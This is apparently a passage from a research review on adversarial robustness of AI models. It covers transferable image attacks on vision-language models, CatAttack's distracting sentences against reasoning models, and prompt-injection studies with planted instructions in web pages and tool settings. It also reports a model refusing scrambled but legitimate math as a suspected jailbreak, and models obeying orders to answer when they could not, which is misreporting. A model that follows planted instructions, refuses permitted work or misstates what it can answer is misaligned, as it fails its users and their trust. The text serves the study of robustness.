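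Gupta and colleagues tried to explain why two earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. They suggest that text is such a model's real input and that an image acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers, since each model converts image vectors for its language model in its own way. If so, altered images should rarely transfer, yet VISTA and O-Attack often transfer to commercial models.

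The likely reason is that the attacks have different aims. An image jailbreak has to make the language model produce text it would normally refuse, which may depend on how that model converts image vectors. VISTA and O-Attack only have to make a dog resemble sewing tools to the image encoder. The rest of the attacked model can then work normally and describe sewing tools. This requires the encoders to share visual features, but the parts that connect them to a language model can differ.

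If that is right, broad training may lead more models to share some weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues note that modern models all train on something close to the whole internet, and that some researchers expect their internal representations to become more alike as the models grow. An attack developed on one model would then work on more of the others. O-Attack already counts against the sufficiency version of the breadth hypothesis, because it needed only three open encoders and a few minutes of computing to make broadly trained commercial models fail at questions they could otherwise answer.

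## Can irrelevant sentences make a reasoning model answer wrongly?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. A stray remark in the question could cause an error in any of those steps, but the extra steps also give the model a chance to identify the remark as irrelevant. The best-known test is CatAttack, which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. The evidence is weak for the claim that made it famous, that a fact about cats can make a model get math problems wrong, but other kinds of added text do cause errors.

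### How CatAttack found its sentences

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to run, so the researchers searched for attacks on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. They gave it 2,000 math problems and set aside the 382 it got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after the problem. V3 answered the new version, and another model compared that answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The procedure adapts a jailbreak method called PAIR. Unlike the search for the 2019 triggers, it needs no gradients and produces ordinary sentences.

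V3 eventually failed on 574 of the problems, or 35%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a language model's output is partly random and it can miss a problem it solved earlier. A model with a 2% chance of error on every attempt would fail at least once in 20 attempts about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). V3's chance errors were probably concentrated in the harder problems, so fewer problems would fail by chance than this calculation suggests, but the study didn't run V3 20 times on the unaltered problems for comparison.

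The researchers then gave the 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family, which appeared to get 114 wrong. When they checked these by hand, only about 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or 3.4% of the 1,618 problems that the search began with.

They picked three sentences from these failures that could follow any problem. They added them to 225 problems from nine sources and ran each version six times on R1 and on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Their "attack success rate" is how many times more often a model erred on the altered problems than on the unaltered ones.

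| Added sentence | R1 | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

R1's error rate rose from 1.5% on the unaltered problems to 4.5% on the combined measure. The distilled model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The abstract reports an increase of more than 300%, but tripling a rate increases it by 200%.

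### Did errors really triple?

The combined measure counts an error if any of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to answer wrongly. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it will make at least one error in three attempts 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), even without an attack. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the distilled model. The measured rates are almost the same, at 4.5% and 8.0%.

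The baseline seems to be the error rate for a single attempt, not for three. Rajeev and colleagues averaged it over ten runs of each unaltered problem, which makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise it. Their description is brief, but they also compare the individual sentences with this baseline, which makes sense only if it covers a single attempt.

The sentences may still have had an effect, because a model's errors are not independent. It tends to miss the same hard problems each time, and if all its errors fell on the same problems, three attempts would produce no more failures than one. The table suggests a good deal of overlap. R1's error rates with the three sentences were about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%, which add up to about 7%, but the combined rate was only 4.5%. If errors on the unaltered problems overlap to the same extent, three attempts at those problems would produce a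 combined rate of about 2.9%. The sentences would then have raised the rate about 1.6-fold for R1 and about 1.5-fold for the distilled model.

Even these estimates rest on few errors. Six runs of 225 problems produce 1,350 answers, so an error rate of 1.5% is about 20 wrong answers and 3.0% is about 40. These wrong answers are probably concentrated in a few problems.

The claim about cats is even weaker. According to the abstract, the cat fact more than doubles a model's chance of a wrong answer, but in the results table it made no difference to R1 and raised the distilled model's errors by 24%. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* repeated the doubling claim. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* began by reporting that phrases like the cat fact can triple error rates, but later correctly gave the 4.5% figure as the result for all three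 sentences.

R1 was trained on very broad data, so an irrelevant sentence that reliably made it answer wrongly would count against the sufficiency version of the breadth hypothesis. These results barely count against it, because R1 got about 97% of its answers right even with the most harmful of the three sentences.

### Is "around 175" irrelevant?

The question about 175 was the most effective against R1, but it isn't irrelevant in the way the cat fact is. Rajeev and colleagues call it a numerical hint, and both they and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describe it as misleading. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses eight kinds of follow-up to put pressure on a model that has already answered. They include "Are you sure?" and a question much like the one about 175, "Should the answer be…?", with a wrong answer filled in.

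A question like this tests whether a model will stick to its own working when the user seems to expect a different result. It still counts as a capability attack because the right answer stays the same. But a model might be good at ignoring noise and still defer too readily to a user.

One of the study's examples shows R1 doing this. A geometry problem gives two sides of a triangle, 86 and 97, and some other conditions, and asks for the third side, which is 61. R1 solved the original problem in 2,346 tokens. With the question about 175 added, it used 16,420 tokens, made an early mistake with the lengths and could not find a consistent answer. It then wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175" and answered 175, so the hint apparently affected its answer only after the calculation had failed.

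The savings advice can also look relevant in some problems. In another example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and takes ten months to earn back the cost. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625. That is exactly the revenue Kim would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used only the rest to recover the cost (2,500 ÷ 0.8 + 1,500). V3 probably treated the advice as one of the problem's conditions, which is a more understandable mistake than getting a sum wrong because of an unrelated sentence about a cat.

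The example for the 175 question has a different fault. Rajeev and colleagues show the attack changing the answer from 171.43 to 160, but 160 is correct. In the problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Jim therefore weighs a quarter as much as Bob, and Bob weighs 160 pounds. Either the paper gives the two answers in the wrong order or the problem came with a wrong reference answer. Such mistakes matter more than usual in a study that compares error rates of a few percent.

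Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore the added sentences, but they did not test this. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested people on their own distractors and found that people also made some extra mistakes.

### Longer answers

An added sentence can also make a model write far more than it needs to, which makes answers slower and more expensive. The table shows how often answers to the altered problems exceeded a given multiple of the original length.

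| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

The study's introduction also includes the claim that answers at least double in length at least 16% of the time. This is true of the two DeepSeek models but not of OpenAI's. For o1 and o3-mini, the study reports only these increases in length, not error rates.

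The slowdown figures also lack a control. The length of a reasoning model's answer to the same question can vary a lot between runs, so some answers would exceed 1.5 times the original length even without an added sentence. Ordinary variation is less likely to explain the distilled model's 15.3% at four times the length, but researchers would need to run the unaltered problems repeatedly to determine how much of it the sentences caused.

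### The later version of CatAttack

A version presented at the COLM conference in 2025 used a larger test of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Safety News lists DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models tested. The relative increase is hard to interpret without the starting error rate. For example, a model that normally misses 1% of problems would miss 8% after a 700% increase.

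The later version also tested defences. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Extra training on attacked problems made some models more robust to the sentences they had trained on, but new sentences still caused failures. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system also failed when they moved their distractor to a different place.

No published study appears to have repeated CatAttack on the leading models of 2026. Its results are evidence about models from around the start of 2025, so it is unclear whether the three sentences still work.

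### Fixed tests of distraction

CatAttack searches for added sentences that make a model answer wrongly. Other tests use a fixed set of altered problems, so they are easier to repeat but may miss a model's worst failures. GSM-IC, from 2023, adds irrelevant context to word problems, and GSM-Symbolic includes problems with irrelevant quantities. Both helped show that the language models of their time were easy to distract.

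GSM-Plus and MATH-Perturb also change the problems themselves. These changes help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original problem may give its old answer to the new version. But the new version can have a different right answer and may be harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that a failure could then reflect poor arithmetic or a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. Changing a problem in a way that changes its answer is not a capability attack in the sense used here.

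Tests on newer models suggest that distractors do more harm when they resemble the material a model has to reason about. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distracting rules to logic problems, with 576 problems at each level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 85.94% to 76.56%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined less. The open model Qwen3-32B fell about 26 points from 76.74%. On equally long problems without the designed distractors, it still scored 75.69%, so length alone explains very little of its decline.

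*DAGGER* (2026) found something similar in math word problems. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for a person or thing related to the one in the question, so the model had to track which quantity belonged to which. Reasoning models were the most accurate but lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. A fact about sleeping cats is much easier to separate from the problem, which may be why it had so little effect on R1.

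Irrelevant sentences that resemble the relevant ones don't always cause errors. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), the model must follow a four-step chain of deduction among irrelevant rules. Most of the open models tested stayed reliable with 32 such rules, and several, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, made no errors even with 128. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, however, fell to 65% with 64 rules. The short chain probably made this test easier than QMFOL's.

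Large amounts of text unrelated to the task can also lower a model's scores. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added random documents or random chat history to a range of standard tests. The documents cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score by 7.6%, and the chat history cut it by 19.3%. On competition math, the model did slightly better with the chat history (66.7%) than with the documents (63.2%). The chat history's larger average effect came mostly from other tasks, such as those that involve using software tools.

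There is little evidence on the models of late 2026. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on questions about graphs buried in very long texts, and the model's accuracy stayed between 41% and 50% whatever kind of filler surrounded the graphs. The test only compared kinds of filler, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done without any.

### When the problem itself is hard to read

Golikov and colleagues made problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, harder to read without changing the math. They applied 13 transformations to the text and told the models how to reverse each one. Some transformations replaced words with defined substitutes, some reversed the order of words or letters, and some mixed in a second problem that the model had to ignore.

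On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open reasoning models. The open models did fairly well with substituted words. They did worst when a transformation split words into separate letters, and some scored zero. Tokens usually span several letters, so these scores may reflect difficulty reading the text more than difficulty reasoning. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems dropped from 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows to 65% when it ran up and down columns.

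Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as a likely jailbreak. If so, training against jailbreaks made the model easier to disable with scrambled text, though its mathematical ability stayed intact.

A wrong statement in the working can lower accuracy more than noise around the problem. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted a mathematical error into a partly worked solution and had models continue from it. Accuracy fell by 58% for the small Ministral 3B and 56% for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2. The inserted error is more like the question about 175 than the cat fact, because it bears directly on the answer.

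### Wrong answers under pressure

Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reported much larger drops in accuracy. The 291 tasks required a model to recognise that a question had no answer, ask for clarification, or find errors in a draft solution. Some prompts threatened the model with shutdown or replacement, and some ended with an instruction to answer regardless. When a prompt included both, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 49.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 78.5% to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy fell significantly for eight of the 11 models.

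The instruction caused most of this. For unanswerable questions, the instruction was not to refuse or claim insufficient information, and for faulty solutions, it stated that the solution was correct. Both versions ruled out the response that was scored as correct. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable questions but barely changed on answerable ones. The model could still solve problems and had followed an order not to admit when it couldn't. That is a serious weakness in a medical or legal assistant, since developers often include such orders in their own prompts. But it isn't a clear case of a capability attack, because a user who demands a letter from A to D has arguably changed what counts as a correct response.

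Kumar describes the two Claude models as immune and credits Anthropic's training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started at nearly the same accuracy, but Sonnet fell by 1.3 points and Gemini by 16.2, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Sonnet lost 20.2 points on the tasks that required it to ask for clarification, which were a small part of the total.

The study's control conditions are a more direct test of irrelevant text. Adding about 200 tokens of neutral instructions did not significantly change accuracy in ten of the 11 models. Adding a threat, such as shutdown, without the order to answer changed accuracy by less than a further 3 points in every model.

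## Does more reasoning time make models harder to mislead?

Extra reasoning usually makes a model harder to mislead when the attack is text and the task has a clear right answer. It helps less against altered images, and on some tasks designed to distract a model, longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

Extra reasoning steps give a model more chances to dismiss a distraction, but also more chances to be misled by it. For example, the model can resist a planted answer by redoing the calculation and noticing the conflict, or by rereading its instructions to see which text it should ignore.

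### OpenAI's experiment

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the reasoning time by requesting different levels of effort, and did not train the models on attacks. Each prompt contained a math problem, a marked passage where the attacker could write anything, and an instruction to ignore that passage.

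The problems were additions, multiplications and questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. For 66 × 53, these would be 42, 3,499 and 24,486. The attack doesn't change the right answer, so it counts as a capability attack. However, a model that gives the attacker's answer may have done the arithmetic correctly and only failed to separate its instructions from untrusted text.

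One attack filled the passage with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In one transcript, the model considers following the pattern and answering 42, then notes that the examples are inside the passage it should ignore and calculates 3,498 instead.

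The success rate did not always fall steadily with more reasoning time. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the right answer, the attack failed at the shortest reasoning times, became more successful with a little more reasoning, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with almost no time to reason could not produce the answer the attacker wanted. A low success rate at short reasoning times may therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than robustness.

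In another attack, a language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. More reasoning again seemed to help models resist, but this result is harder to interpret because the charts appear to show the total reasoning across each series of attempts, which ended at the first success. If so, an early success would keep the total low and create part of the trend.

The pattern also held in a more realistic test, where the models answered factual questions using a web page that contained planted instructions. In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

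### Where more reasoning helped less

Zaremba and colleagues also tried a white-box attack that inserts optimised vectors into the passage in place of words. With no limit on the vectors' size, a few of them succeeded almost every time. When the vectors were limited to the size of ordinary word vectors, more reasoning made the attack less successful, but using enough vectors still worked well at the longest reasoning times tested. In one transcript, the model reaches the correct answer, 259, repeats that it should ignore the passage, and then outputs 42. This shows that a model's final answer need not follow from its written reasoning. Ordinary users of a commercial model cannot insert such vectors.

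Altered images were also difficult for a version of o1 that accepts images. It classified photos that had been altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning, probably because the model reasons about the image encoder's output, which may no longer contain the information needed to correct the mistake.

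More reasoning did little to stop jailbreaks that reworded harmful requests so that it was unclear whether answering them broke any rule. The model has less to check when there is no clear right answer.

An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. One such prompt made o1-mini much easier to mislead, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Raising the effort setting helps on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

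### Later tests on other models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the model off at a set limit and adding "Wait" if it stopped early. In one test, the text the model had to process contained an unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B ignored that instruction about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Part of this gain may come from letting the model work normally, since 100 tokens is very little for a model trained to reason at length. As in OpenAI's study, more reasoning did not help against harmful requests.

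The benefit can reverse if a model is able to act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call software tools in the middle of their reasoning, and planted instructions to misuse them. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. If each token carries a small risk p of a harmful step, the chance of at least one such step in L tokens is

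1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 55% over 8,000. The real risk varies from token to token. Reaching the right conclusion later doesn't undo an action the model has already taken.

*SecInfer* (2025) found that standard ways of using more computation to answer a question gave only limited protection against planted instructions. These instructions push a model's errors in one direction, so further attempts may repeat the same mistake. But skipping reasoning altogether seems worse. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) argues that this leaves models like Jev, which return a decision directly, vulnerable to false claims planted in web pages.

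In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered questions preceded by 10,000 tokens of random made-up words. Average accuracy barely changed, because the models did better on some questions and worse on others. The researchers therefore ran each question 20 times with the words and 20 times without, and looked at the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy in this group fell by an average of 26.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 for GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off and after a correction for chance.

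A short stretch of reasoning, about 120 tokens on average, sharply reduced GPT-5.4's losses. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce either model's worst losses. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Extra steps seem better at catching slips than at correcting a misunderstanding that later steps depend on.

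Persistent users can also mislead reasoning models. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most kept to their answers better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Because the comparison is between different models, reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

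### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. In one, the prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and other numbers, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With snippets of computer code as distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and higher effort settings improved its accuracy on the code version.

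The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either set a reasoning budget or let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them by length. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own length on questions with five numerical distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. It showed no such decline with set budgets, so confusion may have led R1 to reason for longer, rather than longer reasoning causing the confusion. Claude's accuracy fell under both methods, which is better evidence that longer reasoning itself caused errors.

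The transcripts suggest how this happens. Models tried to use every detail in the prompt and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distractors. In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. When it reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few students' actual grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

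These results don't mean that long reasoning is generally harmful. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, which also adds irrelevant information.

Other studies suggest that training can reduce the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, distractors that more closely resembled the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. The distractors could have caused both changes, although the paper attributes the lower accuracy to the extra reasoning. Its training experiment is more informative. Rewarding the small model Qwen3-4B for correct answers raised its average score with question-like distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised the score to 33.4.

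*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a larger change in a model that answers questions about sound. Before training, the model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. Training that rewarded good reasoning steps removed this decline, but the best result, 77.1%, still came from only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that vision-language reasoning models handled corrupted images about as well as the models they were built from, but were more sensitive to meaningful but irrelevant visual content.

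### Attacks that waste reasoning

Some attacks aim to make a model reason for far too long without changing its answer. CatAttack's sentences sometimes lengthened answers too, but only as a side effect. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) planted unrelated problems in material that a model consults to answer a user's question. On one set of reading questions, this increased reasoning tokens up to 46-fold, while the answers stayed correct.

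This is mainly an attack on cost. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 27 cents and 46,000 cost $12.42. The user also waits longer. But Kumar and colleagues warn that a model may reach its token limit and return an incomplete or empty response. In that case, it is also a capability attack, because the model fails to answer a question it could otherwise have handled.

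Forcing a model to reason for longer can even improve its answers. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025), ten added tokens increased the reasoning of a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, from 574 to 1,914 tokens, and its accuracy on 50 school-level math problems rose from 70% to 92%. A similar Qwen model reasoned for nine times as long, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 88%. Si and colleagues also tried CatAttack's sentence about sleeping cats, and each model got one more problem right than without it.

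### Breadth or computation?

In OpenAI's experiment, the same model became harder to mislead when it had more time to reason. Its pretraining was fixed, so the breadth of that pretraining cannot explain the change. Extra search also made KataGo, which was trained only on Go, somewhat harder to beat.

The breadth of a model's pretraining might still affect how much it gains from extra reasoning, because to use the time well it has to understand the problem, the planted text and the instruction to ignore that text. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing two models that differ only in the breadth of their pretraining, at several reasoning lengths.

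McDonald and colleagues test the related idea that extra computation helps more when the training data resemble the parts of the attacked input. They asked three versions of LLaVA to classify 200 attacked photos, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the ordinary version, from 56.0% to 65.5% for one with a FARE encoder, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for one trained on attacked images throughout. The researchers count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the largest and smallest gains differ by just nine photos, so this test is weak evidence that training on attacks made reasoning more useful.

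A white-box test showed a clearer difference. The researchers added a line to the prompt telling the model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. With a budget of 64/255, the average number of steps a successful attack needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the version trained most heavily on attacks. However, the extra computation came from a longer prompt, and the added text also told the model which source to trust.

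Both tests vary exposure to attacks rather than breadth in general, so they bear mainly on the coverage version of the breadth hypothesis. Two much larger models that lacked this training against attacks gained little from reasoning about the same 200 photos. With 1,000 possible labels, Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 13.0% to 18.0% and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B from 27.0% to 27.5%.

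## Are broadly trained image models harder to fool than narrowly trained ones?

CLIP's accuracy falls to almost zero when an attacker has its weights, but a narrowly trained model might do just as badly. To test the comparison version of the breadth hypothesis, researchers therefore need to run the same attacks on a narrowly trained model of the same design. Most of the attacks described so far were not run on such a model.

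Narrowly trained models for comparison are easiest to find among image classifiers, because researchers have trained hundreds only on ImageNet, a far narrower collection than CLIP's web images. Comparisons suggest that broad training helps models recognize unfamiliar styles of picture but doesn't consistently protect them against image changes computed to fool them, and it can introduce a weakness to words written in the image.

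### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Broad and narrow models rarely have the same clean accuracy, so a fair comparison has to allow for the difference. For natural distribution shifts, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this with a measure called effective robustness. It is the accuracy a model has on a new set of pictures beyond what its accuracy on the standard test would predict:

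ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures. The function β gives the accuracy on the new pictures that ordinary models typically reach for a given standard accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers by fitting a straight line,

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose ordinary classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the new pictures. A classifier that scores 75% and 69% then has an effective robustness of 6 points.

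In a test of 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness did not improve robustness to natural distribution shifts. Only more diverse training data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above the accuracy predicted from its standard ImageNet accuracy, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google scored 0.2 points below its predicted accuracy.

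Few studies attack enough ordinary models to fit such a line for accuracy under attack. A rougher correction is to divide a model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy, which gives the share that survives the attack.

### CLIP and its ImageNet-trained counterparts

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, which introduced the RoZ benchmark. They tested CLIP alongside ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same architectures, using seven natural distribution shifts, three sets of artificially altered pictures and eleven attacks.

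The table shows results for one natural shift, ImageNet-R, and one attack, NES. ImageNet-R is a collection of artistic renditions. NES is a black-box method that estimates the gradient by making small random changes to a photo and recording how they affect the model's output probabilities. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

| Architecture | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet under NES | Share kept |
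|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 35.1% | 57.9% | 76% |
| ResNet50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 60.5% | 30.5% | 51% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 37.7% | 57.5% | 75% |
| ResNet101 | CLIP | 62.3% | 68.0% | 36.2% | 58% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 78.7% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 91% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 69.3% | 41.0% | 65% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.2% | 50.9% | 75.5% | 90% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 77.8% | 42.8% | 64% |

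The CLIP version of ResNet50 is far better on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, at 60.5% against 35.1%. ImageNet-R uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which helps explain how CLIP can score higher there than on ImageNet itself. The CLIP version also does better on five of the other six natural shifts, all except ImageNetV2, whose creators copied the way ImageNet was collected.

The order reverses under NES, where the CLIP version's accuracy is 30.5% and the ImageNet version's is 57.9%. Part of that gap existed before the attack, when their accuracies were 59.9% and 76.1%. Relative to clean accuracy, the CLIP version keeps about half and the ImageNet version about three quarters. The other three pairs show the same pattern.

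The correction matters more for the study's headline finding that CLIP scored 11.8 points lower on average on altered and attacked images. CLIP was already about 16 points behind on unaltered ImageNet photos, so the 11.8-point gap is weak evidence about robustness.

### Does the result hold for other attacks?

Strong white-box attacks make both models fail almost completely. An iterative gradient attack with the same budget cut the accuracy of the ImageNet version of ResNet50 to 0.1% and that of the CLIP version to zero. For each model, nearly every photo therefore has a change within the budget that causes a misclassification, and the NES scores mainly reflect how quickly a weak search finds one.

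Another comparison is the smallest change to a photo that fools each version. With DeepFool, a white-box attack designed to find that change, the median over all the test photos was about 0.5/255 for the ImageNet version and 0.05/255 for the CLIP version. If photos that the model already mislabels are counted as needing no change, CLIP's lower clean accuracy would produce part of this tenfold difference.

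CLIP fared better under transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues created four such attacks using ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier. The CLIP version of ResNet50 kept 87% to 91% of its accuracy, compared with 63% to 74% for the ImageNet version. This is hardly a fair test either, because ResNet-152 was trained on the same data as the ImageNet version and so probably shared more weaknesses with it than with the CLIP version. The two transformer models (ViTs) kept nearly all of their accuracy under these attacks, however they were trained.

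The study calculates that CLIP's average effective robustness across the common attacks is comparable to that of the ImageNet models. That average combines attacks that break both kinds of model completely, some that CLIP resists better, and others that it resists worse. It is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but a different choice of attacks could easily have changed the result.

The dataset matters too. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels, NES left the CLIP version of ResNet50 with 17.7% accuracy and the ImageNet-trained version with 1.1%. The ImageNet-trained models kept the features they had learned from ImageNet, and only their final layer was trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they were tested on the task they had been trained for, which may have made them harder to fool. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet-trained transformers also did better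 than CLIP on CIFAR-10.

### What else differs between the models?

Even if every attack had ranked the models in the same order, RoZ could not have shown that breadth caused it, because CLIP also learned from captions instead of labels, was trained on hundreds of times as many images and classified ImageNet photos zero-shot. The attack tests on ImageNet used only 1,000 photos. NES ran for at most 20 steps, and a longer search might have changed the gap.

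The architectures also differ slightly. CLIP's transformers have an extra normalisation layer, for example, though this one is probably harmless. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025), adding the layer to an ordinary vision transformer helped it cope with random noise.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) had similar problems. It compared CLIP models with label-trained models of the same architecture and found the label-trained models did better on most robustness tests, except those with sketches and artistic renditions. But the label-trained transformer started with 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.0% for the CLIP one. The label-trained models had also trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, so their training was less narrow than that of the controls in RoZ.

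The RoZ attacks are therefore evidence against the strong claim that broad training reliably makes a model harder to attack. They don't show whether breadth itself helps, hurts or makes no difference, all else being equal.

### Why CLIP does better on sketches

For natural shifts, researchers have come much closer to isolating the cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five explanations: the number of training images, their variety, learning from captions, text prompts at test time, and CLIP's training method, which matches true image-caption pairs and separates false ones.

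To test the role of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 labeled ImageNet photos. They trained one model on the photos with these captions, as CLIP was trained, and another with the same image network on the same photos with ordinary labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, so learning from language made no visible difference when the images were the same. Neither model came close to the original CLIP.

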